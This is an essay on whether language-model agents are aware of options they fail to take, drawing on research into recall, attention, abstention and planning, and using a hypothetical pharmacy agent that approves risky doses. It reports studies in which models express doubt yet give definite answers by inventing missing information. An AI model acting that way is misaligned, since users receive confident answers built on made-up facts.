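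The same steps can bring an option to mind in one context and fail to in another. Suppose an agent's context window contains two notes about a prescription, "the dose is well above the usual range" and "the customer is in a hurry". The last line is either "Check the dose" or "Check the queue". The state at the last position has three numbers, which measure how strongly it represents a prescription, an unusual dose and a hurry. The first number is 1 in both cases, and attention supplies the other two. The note that matches the last line gets an attention score of 2, and the other note gets 0.

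The weights store one pattern, (0.5, 2, 0), with a constant of −1, and associate it with "telephone the doctor" at a strength of 1.5. At the end, "approve" scores 3, and "query" scores whatever strength "telephone the doctor" has reached.

| Step | "Check the dose" | "Check the queue" |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the note about the dose | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| State (prescription, unusual dose, hurry) | (1, 0.88, 0.12) | (1, 0.12, 0.88) |
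| Match with the stored pattern | 0.5 + 1.76 − 1 = 1.26 | 0.5 + 0.24 − 1 = −0.26 |
| After f removes negative numbers | 1.26 | 0 |
| Strength of "telephone the doctor" | 1.89 | 0 |
| Probability of "query" rather than "approve" | 25% | 5% |

The weights and the two notes are the same in both columns, so the agent has the same stored knowledge and the same facts in front of it. The three words at the end determine whether the option becomes active. Even with the better cue, "approve" is the more likely word. If the agent always picks the most likely word, it approves the prescription in both cases, and nobody could tell from its answer that the option was active in one of them.

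Real models are far messier, with thousands of numbers in each state and most features spread across many of them. They also differ in where they store facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that blocking the early feedforward layers badly damaged recall in most GPT-family models, while in most Qwen models the early attention layers mattered more. The mapping can allow for this, because attention also has weights.

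There is also evidence that changing a model's weights changes what it stores. Chalmers describes experiments in which researchers located the layer most important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" and altered it so that the model answered "Rome". The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The researchers had changed an association that worked from one cue but not from another, which is less than we usually mean by a belief.

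### Text the model has but does not use

A model can have information in its context window without being occurrently aware of it. In the example, both notes were in the window all along, but the one about the dose had almost no effect when the last line was about the queue. So we can't identify what a model is occurrently aware of just by separating what it learned in training, which is in the weights, from what someone has just told it, which is in the context window.

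A language model can fail to use facts in its context window even when it can repeat them. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) gives an example in which inserting 25,000 blank spaces into a problem led a model to the wrong answer, even though it could still extract the question and every condition correctly.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found that models can represent information in their activations yet struggle to use it in their answers. They assigned unrelated words to the points of a hidden grid or line with 16 or 25 places. On the grids, they showed four fairly small models a long sequence of words produced by a random walk, in which each step led to a neighbouring word. As the walk went on, the activations for neighbouring words became more alike, so that the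 researchers could see the grid's layout in them. The models could continue the walk directly from where it stopped. They struggled when the walk was in a user's message and they had to give the next word in a separate reply, although their activations reflected the grid just as well.

In a second task, the models saw several examples of a rule, such as "move two places down the grid", and had to apply it to a new word. On the smaller grid, they were right about 40 per cent of the time for rules of one or two steps. Guessing a neighbour at random would have been right about 30 per cent of the time for one-step rules. When the researchers wrote out the coordinates of each word, some models scored above 75 per cent, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The leading reasoning models of early 2026, which could work through the problem in writing, had only limited success.

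Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert in a given context if researchers can decode it but it plays no causal role in the response. Other representations do affect the response. For example, Goldstein and Levinstein describe a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. A probe could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When researchers altered those activations, the model's moves changed to suit the altered board, so the model was evidently using its representation of the board to choose moves.

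An inert representation probably doesn't count as occurrent awareness. Anne's thought of the telephone made no difference to what she did either, but she could have acted on it, mentioned it to a colleague or weighed it against closing time. The models in the grid experiment failed to use what they had encoded when the task required it.

### Whether the context window is like a notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man called Otto who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. He wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, so he looks up the address in his notebook and finds that it is on 53rd Street. Inga wants to go too, and she remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. He always has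 it with him, consults it easily and trusts what it contains, and he wrote the address there because he had accepted it as true.

If Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto's notebook holds some of his beliefs, text in the context window might count as dispositional awareness, although it is not in the weights and not yet in the activations. In one way a model depends on this text even more than Otto depends on his notebook. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tested how nine models changed their estimates when new evidence arrived. The models retained an answer but not how strong the evidence for it was, and worked that out again from the text each time. A person who had watched a coin land heads 64 times would usually remember that this was a lot of evidence, even without the record.

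The comparison with Otto's notebook is weaker on trust and origin. Otto wrote his own notes and believes them, but most of an agent's context window comes from other people, and the agent should not simply believe some of it, such as a message from a stranger. The closest match to the notebook is therefore text the agent wrote itself, such as its earlier reasoning or a file of notes that it loads at the start of each session. Its operator's instructions also have a fair claim to count as its memory if it reliably follows them. Otto's notebook counts as his memory only because he turns to it when he needs it, and an agent may not do that with a sentence on page 60 of a pasted manual, so that sentence has a poor claim.

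### Active without appearing in the text

Stored knowledge can become active in a model without the model ever writing it down. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) reviews evidence that a model's internal states can indicate whether an answer will be correct before the model has written out its reasoning. In some experiments, a model working through a question in several steps first internally recalled the person or thing that linked the steps.

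In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic published evidence that some activations have a special role. The full paper is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the work for general readers. The researchers measured how a small change in a model's activations would affect the words it produced then or later, and averaged this over a thousand prompts. Their method lists the words that a given activation generally disposes the model to say. When a model had to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the reply.

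Only a few such concepts are strongly active at once. When the researchers suppressed them, the model could still produce fluent text and make many automatic inferences, but it did poorly at more complex internal reasoning. This is close to what Levy means by consciousness. If a model has such a workspace, on his view an option should probably count as conscious only if it is in the workspace. An option elsewhere in the activations might be more like the features of the road that guided Kenneth Parks's driving while he was asleep.

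However, the method mostly detects concepts that match a single token, whereas an option such as "ask the doctor to confirm the dose" takes several. The researchers also say the resemblance to the brain is only partial, because a model lacks the loops through which the brain is thought to broadcast information back to its specialised systems.

Written reasoning is much easier to read than activations, but Chalmers points out that it often misrepresents what happens inside the model and probably leaves a good deal out. If an agent writes "I could ask the doctor", we can reasonably conclude that the option was active, especially since the sentence joins the context window and can influence everything that follows. The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence that the option was inactive, so researchers have to look for unmentioned options in the activations.

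### How much work lies between stored and active

A serious objection to the mapping is that it ignores how much computation a model needs to activate what it has stored. Chalmers concedes that if a system believes p, it arguably also has a dispositional belief in "p or q" for every q, and so has infinitely many attitudes. He suggests that a researcher recording a system's attitudes could list only the active ones, or only the most important.

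A language model might retrieve p directly from its weights without storing "p or q" there. To answer a question about "p or q", it would have to retrieve p and then apply a general rule of logic. One of these processes can fail where the other succeeds.

One agent's weights might directly associate an unusual dose with asking the doctor. Another agent might have stored only that doctors write prescriptions and that people can usually explain what they have written, and would have to combine these facts to work out that it can ask. In Audi's terms, the first agent has something like a dispositional belief that it can ask the doctor, while the second has only a disposition to believe it.

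Combining even two stored facts can be hard for a model that doesn't write out its steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about birth years that required first identifying another person. Only the largest, with 8 billion weights, got about half of these questions right, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of background text came before the question. The leading models are much bigger and presumably do better, but it would still be a mistake to credit a model with knowing everything that follows from what it has stored.

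One could repair the mapping by counting an option as stored only if the model can activate it within a set limit on computation. Any particular limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but Levy's phrase "effortlessly and easily" is at least as vague. Researchers can also count a model's layers and written steps, which they can't do for Beth.

Beckmann's paper suggests another way to separate storage from inference. For any feature that a layer produces, divide the largest absolute weight leading to it by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights leading to it. If one input supplies nine-tenths of the total, the ratio is 0.9 and the layer appears to be recalling something. If ten inputs contribute equally, the ratio is 0.1 and the layer appears to be combining them. But the same multiplication can be interpreted mathematically as either recall or combination, and Beckmann offers the ratio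 as a proposal for researchers to test. A network may have no sharp boundary between storing an option and being able to construct it.

We could describe a model's circuits directly instead of its stored and active attitudes. Chalmers accepts that a description of the algorithm will often predict behaviour better, but it doesn't give the agent's reasons. This matters for blame, because people need a description that includes courses of action to tell whether an agent passed up a safer one.

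### Whether a model believes anything

All of this assumes that it makes sense to speak of a model's attitudes. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), however, surveys a range of philosophical theories of belief and concludes that almost all of them allow agents built on language models to have beliefs.

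*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model's outputs cohere as they would if it had a settled view of the world. Early models did poorly, but highly capable ones were coherent enough that one could predict their behaviour by attributing beliefs to them. The tests covered only single decisions, and the paper acknowledges that a sceptic could accept all of its results and still deny that models believe anything. In the 2026 version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein say that it seems natural to describe a coding agent as having beliefs about the program it is working on, but they add that users set its goals and that its behaviour depends heavily on the wording of its prompts.

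Chalmers avoids the dispute by introducing generalized attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat represents the temperature and has a target for it, whether or not it believes or wants anything. An agent can represent the option of querying a dose in the same sense. This answers the objection to the mapping, but the standard is so low that a thermostat meets it, and nobody blames a thermostat. A philosopher who thinks the epistemic condition requires real belief could accept the whole mapping and still hold that no model has ever met the condition.

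Another question is who or what has the attitudes. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people interact with something tied to a particular conversation and its memory, not with the model in the abstract. He says that it has quasi-beliefs, meaning that its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with beliefs. On this view, thousands of agents can run on the same weights at once. They share all the knowledge stored in the weights, but each has its own context window and activations.

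### Five agents in one pharmacy chain

Suppose a chain of pharmacies uses agents to check prescriptions. Each agent can approve a prescription or send a message to any address, and the doctor's address is at the top of the form. Several agents receive prescriptions for a blood thinner at a risky dose. Each notes that the patient might bleed and has run out of tablets, then approves the prescription. The agents differ in where, if anywhere, they hold the idea of asking the doctor about the dose.

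| Agent | Weights | Context window, before it starts | Activations | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no | no |
| C | yes | no | no | no |
| D | no | no | no | no |
| E | no | yes | no | no |

Agent A, like Anne, has the option in mind. It writes that it could and probably should ask the doctor, but that the queue is long, and then approves the prescription. If it had not written this, the option might still have been active, in which case the table would have "yes" under activations and "no" under written reasoning.

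Agent B runs on the same weights as A and has a short, uncluttered context window, but nothing in that context happens to activate the idea of querying the doctor. If the customer had typed "Are you sure?", B would have contacted the doctor at once.

Agent C has the same weights, but its window is full of alarm reports and angry messages. It writes "What else could I do?" and finds no answer. This is plausible because models sometimes fail to produce facts that their weights encode. Carla remembered the call an hour later at home. The nearest equivalent for C would be a new session with the same prescription but without the reports and messages, in which the model immediately suggests a query. But if Chalmers is right that each conversation is a separate agent, the one that remembers is a different agent with the same weights, and its success shows only that C had the option stored in its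 weights.

Agent D learned in training that pharmacies dispense whatever the doctor has written. It might still work out that it could message the address on the form, in which case it has a disposition to believe the option is open. If its training has made even that thought unlikely, it lacks the disposition too. A real agent like D would be hard to find, because widely used models were trained on a lot of text about pharmacies. They are more likely to lack information about local arrangements, such as an emergency line the chain set up last week.

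Agent E is in that position, and it has no counterpart among the four women. Its weights contain nothing about the emergency line, but a sentence in the middle of a long manual in its context window explains that staff can use the line to query a dose. A pharmacist with the same manual on her shelf might never have reached that page, but E processed every word of the manual before it approved the prescription, and the sentence still had no effect on what it did.

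## How easily a model retrieves what it has stored

The weights of Agents B and C both contain the idea of asking the doctor, but neither agent comes up with it. If real models almost never failed this way, they could easily retrieve almost anything they had stored, and it wouldn't much matter whether blame requires storage or easy retrieval. Researchers have measured such failures quite thoroughly for facts, but the evidence for options is thinner and harder to interpret.

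### Empty shelves and lost keys

A model that gives a wrong answer may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. An ordinary accuracy score doesn't distinguish these cases. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated them with WikiProfile, a test that asks ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested 13 models with and without thinking, meaning written reasoning before the answer. Each model answered every question eight times in each condition, and another model marked the answers, which numbered more than four million.

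One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test whether a model has encoded this, the researchers show it the Wikipedia text leading up to Paterson's name and ask it to continue. Such passages are typically about 100 words long. In another version, they replace the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist. To test whether the model knows the fact, they remove the text and ask four questions. Two give the band and ask for the bassist, and two give the bassist and ask for the band. Each pair has one version close to Wikipedia's wording and one in everyday language.

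If g(q) is the share of correct answers among those the marker could grade as right or wrong, the definitions are:

encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two questions with the text

known: g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions without it

The researchers always measure encoding without thinking, because a model that thinks might work the fact out instead of reproducing it. They measure knowledge both ways, which gives five profiles:

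- encoding failure: the model has not encoded the fact and doesn't know it;
- recall failure: it has encoded the fact but doesn't know it, even with thinking;
- recall with thinking: it has encoded the fact but knows it only with thinking;
- direct recall: it has encoded the fact and knows it without thinking;
- inference without encoding: it has not encoded the fact but gets it right with thinking, perhaps by deduction or a good guess.

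The table gives the percentage of facts with each profile for four of the models. Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 were among the strongest in the study, and the two Gemma3 models differ mainly in size.

| Profile | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
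| Direct recall | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Inference without encoding | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The frontier models encode 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without thinking they can't recall about 25 to 33 per cent of them. Making a model larger mostly increases the number of facts it encodes. From the smallest to the largest Gemma3 model, encoding failures fall from 85 to 23 per cent, while recall failures become more common because the larger model has more encoded facts to recall.

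The definitions create some of this gap. A model has encoded a fact if it succeeds once, but a single failure is enough to rule out knowledge, so a model that always names the bassist but can't name the band doesn't count as knowing the fact. The definitions don't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 also missed the easier questions, like naming the bassist, for about 17 per cent of the facts it had encoded. The test for encoding is also very lenient. Someone who can supply the last word of a verse only after hearing the rest of it has certainly stored the word, but can't readily recall it.

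Recall was worst for obscure facts. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least-visited fifth. It could directly recall 84.6 per cent of the encoded facts from the most-visited pages, but only 63.3 per cent of those from the least-visited. A seldom-used procedure may likewise be stored almost as reliably as a common one but be much harder to recall.

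### Facts asked backwards

A model that learns "A is B" often can't name A when given B. Researchers call this the reversal curse, and Calderon and colleagues found it in 12 of their 13 models. Among the facts GPT-5 had encoded, it answered 82.9 per cent in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse. Wording made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests.

The reversal effect disappeared when the models could choose from four answers. Reverse questions were then easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

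That may be more than the result shows. A feedforward layer stores a pattern together with associated information, and here the pattern may be the band and the associated information its bassist. Paterson's name alone wouldn't match that pattern. But when a list of answers includes "Love and Money", the model can go from the band to Paterson, which is the direction it learned. It could also rule out the other three bands. So the model could still recognize the right answer even if its weights contained no link from the bassist to the band.

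The direction in which a model learned an association may matter a great deal for recalling options. An agent starts from a situation and has to find something to do, but manuals often name a procedure first and then explain when to use it. A model that learned "the query function is for prescriptions with unusual doses" would have to recall the function when it saw an unusual dose, which reverses the order it learned. If models recall procedures the way they recall facts about bands, the model would recognise the query function as the right step more often than it would think of it unaided. This is a conjecture, since WikiProfile contains encyclopedic facts and not courses of action.

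### What brings a stored fact back

In the models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had encoded but didn't directly know. This seems odd, because naming a bassist doesn't require working through steps. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations. Thinking might make a model's answers more varied, so that one of the eight is right by luck. It might let the model deduce the answer from other facts, or it might help the model find the fact itself.

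More variety would make the answers less consistent, but these models became more consistently right. Deduction is harder to rule out. Thinking let the models produce only about 5 to 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded, which suggests that it mostly helps them retrieve facts they have stored. But, as the researchers acknowledge, a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to deduce it. They still prefer the third explanation, because the questions don't call for deduction. Thinking also helped most where recall was weakest. It raised GPT-5's recall of encoded facts by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which left a gap of only two points between the two types.

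*Thinking to Recall*, a companion study by Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), examines how thinking helps a model retrieve what it has stored. In one experiment, the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think.", repeated until the text was as long as before. Compared with no thinking, this raised accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on one set of questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on another. Writing the phrase once helped less than repeating it. The model apparently used the extra tokens to continue computing, regardless of their content.

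The content of the reasoning also helps. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model named the wrong man without thinking, but with thinking it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts from this reasoning, removed the one that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking switched off. It still answered correctly. When they gave it meaningless text of similar length instead, it named the seventh king. People search their memories in much the same way, going through what they remember until they recall the missing item.

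The method has a drawback, because a model can also recall false information. On the harder set of questions, 41.4 per cent of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. On the easier set, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent. Hard questions probably exaggerate the difference by producing both false memories and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

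A prompt can help a model retrieve what it has stored. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, tested models on medical codes, such as 57.95, which stands for replacing an indwelling urinary catheter. The codes form a hierarchy, and reasoning models tend to go down it from chapter to group to procedure. When asked directly, DeepSeek-V3 chose the right description 54.1 per cent of the time and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, 77.8 per cent. When prompted to go through the hierarchy first, they scored 71.7 and 79.2 per cent, so the gap shrank from 23.7 points to 7.5. Evidently DeepSeek-V3 had stored many of these codes but lacked a good way of looking them up.

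A vaguer prompt helps much less. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) added "think step-by-step" to trivia questions, which raised GPT-OSS-20B's recall from 60.1 to 61.2 per cent. The model was already reasoning before it answered, so the phrase could help only a little. Making models skip their reasoning lowered their recall by 6.9 points on average.

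Practice works better. When Ma and Hewitt trained the same model by rewarding correct trivia answers, its recall rose from 60.1 to 70.0 per cent, and by 4.2 points on a separate set of questions. The gain on trivia, at least, might have come from learning new facts. Zhang and colleagues ruled this out more carefully. They gathered facts that are common in training text but that the model Qwen3-8B could not produce, then rewarded it for correct answers about rare facts involving different kinds of relation. Its score on the common facts rose from zero to 10.1 per cent, compared with only 0.96 per cent when it was trained to copy correct answers instead. So a developer can make stored knowledge easier to retrieve without adding to it, though this training recovered only about a tenth of the missing facts.

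Related facts can serve as cues even when they don't contain the answer. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave fairly small models a question and a few connected facts, and trained them to write down the missing links for a second model to use. According to an automated assessment, more than 80 per cent of the links did not follow from the facts supplied, and direct prompting had failed to elicit more than half of them.

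### How close this comes to Levy's test

The profiles resemble Levy's idea of personal availability, or easy retrieval. Direct recall seems to meet this standard, and recall failure doesn't. Recall with thinking would fall somewhere in between, since Calderon and colleagues compare it to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

Whether a stored fact counts as easy to retrieve depends on how much effort thinking takes. Ma and Hewitt report that GPT-OSS-20B used an average of 94 tokens of reasoning before its extra training, which is a short paragraph. That much reasoning is ordinary for a model that normally reasons before it answers, so it seems fair to count a fact as easy to retrieve if that is all it takes. Beth, similarly, could reasonably have spent twenty seconds thinking. The same fact may not be easy to retrieve for an agent that has to respond at once, or whose operator has switched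 its reasoning off.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. WikiProfile requires success on all four questions, whereas Levy requires only that a large range of ordinary cues would prompt recall. By his standard, a model that can always name the bassist when given the band may well have the fact available when someone mentions the band. The researchers also ask each question with nothing else in the context window. Like a test of Carla on an average evening, this would wrongly pass Agent C.

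The most important difference is that WikiProfile always prompts the model with a question. A model with direct recall can answer "Whom can a pharmacist contact about a doubtful dose?", but that question nearly supplies the option. Beth would have answered it instantly, but nobody asked her. A high score on a test of facts therefore shows that an agent could retrieve an option if asked about it, but not whether the option would occur to it while it was busy with something else.

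### When somebody names the option

Researchers can study how easily a model retrieves an option by putting it in a situation where that option is clearly right, measuring how often the model takes it, and then naming the option to see how the rate changes. Asking for missing information is a good option to test because a model can always do it. Suppose someone writes that a vet has prescribed their dog 5 milligrams of a steroid per kilogram of body weight, and asks how much to give. The dog's weight is missing, so the sensible reply is to ask for it.

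*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer. It counted a response as abstaining if the model asked for clarification, said it did not know or pointed out what was wrong with the question. The models did very well on a set of questions whose answers nobody knows, but almost never abstained on medical questions from which the researchers had removed all the details about the patient. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the absolute abstention rates are probably out of date.

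The researchers then added a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the context window, that described when a model should abstain. Both ordinary models and those trained to reason abstained more often, but they did not become significantly more likely to abstain when they should have answered. The models could already ask or decline, so the prompt gave them no new ability.

In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) had three open models continue real conversations and gave them one of three ways to leave: calling a tool, writing a special word, or answering a direct question that the researchers inserted after the model's replies. Depending on the model and the method, the models left 0.28 to 32 per cent of the conversations. The researchers think the true range is more like 0.06 to 7 per cent, because the conversations had begun with other models, which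 seems to encourage leaving, and some exits were mistakes.

All three methods offer the exit, so we can't tell from these rates how much difference the offer made. Comparing them with a case without the offer would in a sense be trivial, because a chat model ordinarily can't end a conversation. The tool creates that option rather than reminding the model of one it had overlooked. But models could refuse requests throughout, and in up to 13 per cent of the real conversations a model left without having refused anything, so the exit isn't just another way to refuse.

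### Reminder, permission or suggestion

Suppose the prescription agent starts querying doubtful doses as soon as its instructions mention the query function. The mention may have reminded the agent of something it had stored, in which case it was like Beth. Or the agent may have learned from it that querying was allowed. In that case the option may have been active all along, and the agent was closer to the version of Dina who believes that pharmacists must never question a prescription. The agent may also have taken the mention as a hint that its operator wanted more queries. If so, we can learn little from its new behaviour about what it was aware of before.

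The prompt in AbstentionBench names the option of abstaining, allows it, encourages it and explains when to use it. In the reasoning that Kirichenko and colleagues examined, models often expressed doubt and then gave a definite answer anyway, sometimes after inventing the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to say when it isn't.

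Although the models had noticed the problem, they may still have needed reminding that they could ask about it. Beth noticed that the dose was dangerous and never thought of the telephone. Similarly, a model that writes "the weight isn't given, so I'll assume 10 kilograms" may not have thought of asking for the dog's weight, or it may have considered asking and judged that its users want answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the models were held back by their training, which rewards correct final answers. They found that training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average in the two models where they could make the comparison.

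The exit study has stronger signs of suggestion. The tool's description is fairly neutral, telling a model that it may use the tool if it "would prefer to switch to a new interaction". The direct question is framed as a well-being check and asks whether the model has felt disrespected, upset or uncomfortable, so it supplies reasons for leaving along with the exit. Some models' answers also depended heavily on whether staying or leaving came first in the question. Ensign and colleagues worry that even the tool might lead a model to think it is supposed to leave.

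Some exits don't seem to involve any understanding of the option. When the researchers reviewed 8,319 conversations that Qwen2.5-7B had left in answer to the direct question about leaving, they found that 1,852 of the exits were errors. In many of these, the user had been asking for translations or rewordings, and the model treated the question as more text to process. Asking the model to confirm its choice caught only three of the errors unless it could reason first. An agent's choice of an option that someone has just named is therefore weak evidence that it understood the option.

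A better experiment would give the prescription agent one of several extra sentences and compare the results:

- "Before you decide, consider what else you could do."
- "You do not have to approve or reject every prescription."
- "The query function sends a message to the doctor."
- "If in doubt, query the doctor."

The first sentence prompts a search without naming anything, so if it works, the agent could find the option once it looked. The second gives permission without naming the option. If it works as well as the third, forgetting was probably not the main problem. The fourth is an open suggestion. The researchers would also need prescriptions with nothing wrong with them. A crude suggestion should produce more queries for these too, whereas a reminder should mostly change what the agent does with doubtful prescriptions. AbstentionBench passes this check, but its prompt explained when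 to abstain, so the models may simply have followed good instructions.

Even these sentences wouldn't completely separate the three effects. People rarely mention a function in a set of instructions unless they are happy for someone to use it. A colleague who tells Beth "you can ring the doctor, you know" reminds her of the option, assures her that it's allowed, and hints that she should take it.

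### Options named a long time ago

An instruction that names an option can lose its effect by the time the option matters. Ensign and colleagues note that a model that uses long contexts poorly may forget about an exit tool, because the tool's description stays in the system prompt while the conversation grows. They list this as a drawback of the method but did not measure it. It fits the earlier finding that blank space alone can make a model fail to use facts it can still repeat.

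The earlier example of the agent with two notes shows one way this can happen. The note about the dose had an attention score of 2. If there are n other notes that all score 0, the share of attention that goes to the dose is:

share = e² / (e² + n)

With one other note, the note's share of the attention is 0.88. In that example, "telephone the doctor" becomes active only if the share is above 0.25, which allows for 22 other notes. With a twenty-third, the option is no longer active, although the note about the dose is still there and the weights haven't changed. To hold a quarter of the attention among n others, a note needs a score of ln(n/3), or about 8.1 for 10,000 others. The required score grows slowly with n, so a model can find a sentence in a very long document if the request clearly points to it. The model is much more likely to miss a sentence that nothing in the task points to.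 Real models are less brittle than this because they have many attention mechanisms, but each one still divides its attention in the same way.

Long stretches of useless text can also make it harder for a model to recall what is stored in its weights. When Gekhman and colleagues varied the length of their "Let me think." filler, recall on the harder questions improved up to about 2,000 tokens, then got steadily worse at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000. This makes Agent C's failure more believable. The alarm reports and angry messages in its context window would probably impair recall more than a repeated phrase would, because they have meaningful content.

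An operator could avoid the problem by mentioning the query function again just before each decision, much as the direct question in the exit study is asked afresh after the model's replies. Agent E would then be reminded of the emergency line when it needed it, instead of having it only on a distant page of the manual. But the closer the reminder comes to the decision, the more it resembles the colleague's question "Why don't you ring the doctor?", and the less we can learn from the agent's answer about what it could have retrieved by itself.

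## Whether a model represents the options it does not take

A reminder can show that Agent B could have retrieved the idea of asking the doctor, but not whether that idea was active when B approved the prescription. The idea may never have come up, or it may have come up and been outweighed by the long queue without appearing in anything B wrote, which would make B more like Anne than Beth. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look for the unchosen option inside the model before it acts.

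### Rats at a junction

Neuroscientists have the same problem with animals, which can't tell anyone what they considered. In 2007, Johnson and Redish recorded from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, in rats running mazes with T-shaped junctions. Many cells there fire mainly when the rat is in one place, so researchers can work out a location from the pattern of firing. This is usually roughly where the rat is, but as a rat came to a difficult junction, the decoded location moved ahead of it, first down one path and then down the other. *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* (Kay, Chung and colleagues, 2019) later reported a more regular pattern, in which activity alternated between the two paths ahead at 8 Hz.

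*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) starts from the 2007 recordings and separates three claims about an option a system didn't take. The content claim is that the system holds information about the option. The computation claim is that the system constructs this information at the time, for instance by working out where a path leads. The influence claim is that the information helps determine what the system does. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others.

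The rats' brains held content about both paths, and the steady outward movement of the location they represented looks like computation. It is less certain that this activity influenced the rats' choices. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain’s ‘GPS system’ toggles between present and possible future paths*, the alternation that Kay and colleagues found grew stronger as rats neared the decision point, but it didn't seem to directly control which path they took.

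Occurrent awareness doesn't require all three. Anne had the call in mind without rehearsing the conversation, and the thought didn't change what she did. But the option must have been active in a form that could have changed behavior, because information that a model can't use, as in the experiment with hidden grids, isn't enough. Testing for this by deleting a rejected option from a model's activations would show very little, since the model would probably do the same thing. A more informative test would be to strengthen the rejected option, or to weaken the chosen one and see whether the rejected one takes over.

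### Rhymes held in reserve

Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2025 on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, so it did not wait until the end of that line to look for a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". Similar edits at other positions had no effect.

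This is good evidence that the model represented "habit" as an option it didn't take. The researchers could detect the word in advance even though the model didn't write it, and when they removed the competing word, the model wrote "habit" instead.

The same study includes a case much closer to the pharmacy example. A woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had severe pain below the ribs, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests, and Claude could ask about only one other symptom. It asked about disturbed vision, a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, although nobody had mentioned that condition. Claude's features for pre-eclampsia were active, and its features for gallbladder and bile duct disease were active more weakly. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude instead asked about loss of appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disease. Apparently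 the rejected diagnosis was active and could guide the next question. The researchers describe this as a single, brief case study, and they chose both examples themselves.

Other researchers have repeated the rhyming experiment on many more models. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, using 1,050 lines of verse and 500 questions. It steered the models by adding a chosen direction to their activations as they ran. Steering at the end of a line changed the rhyme the models later wrote. Steering also changed their answers to questions and the words leading up to those answers, such as the "an" before "elephant".

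Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, got a less encouraging result with a different method. They could read the coming rhyme at the line break in models from three families, more clearly in the larger ones. They then copied activations from one run of a model into another, a technique called activation patching, and found that only Gemma-3-27B depended on the rhyme information at the line break.

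The two findings are compatible. Steering shows that a model will follow an added signal, but that signal can be stronger than any the model would produce by itself. Patching is a better guide to whether the model was already relying on the information. So in most of these models, the rhyme may have been readable at the line break without the model using it there.

Most of this research also concerns the word that a model goes on to write. It shows that models prepare for what they are about to do, but not that they represent another option they could still take.

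### Other routes and other answers

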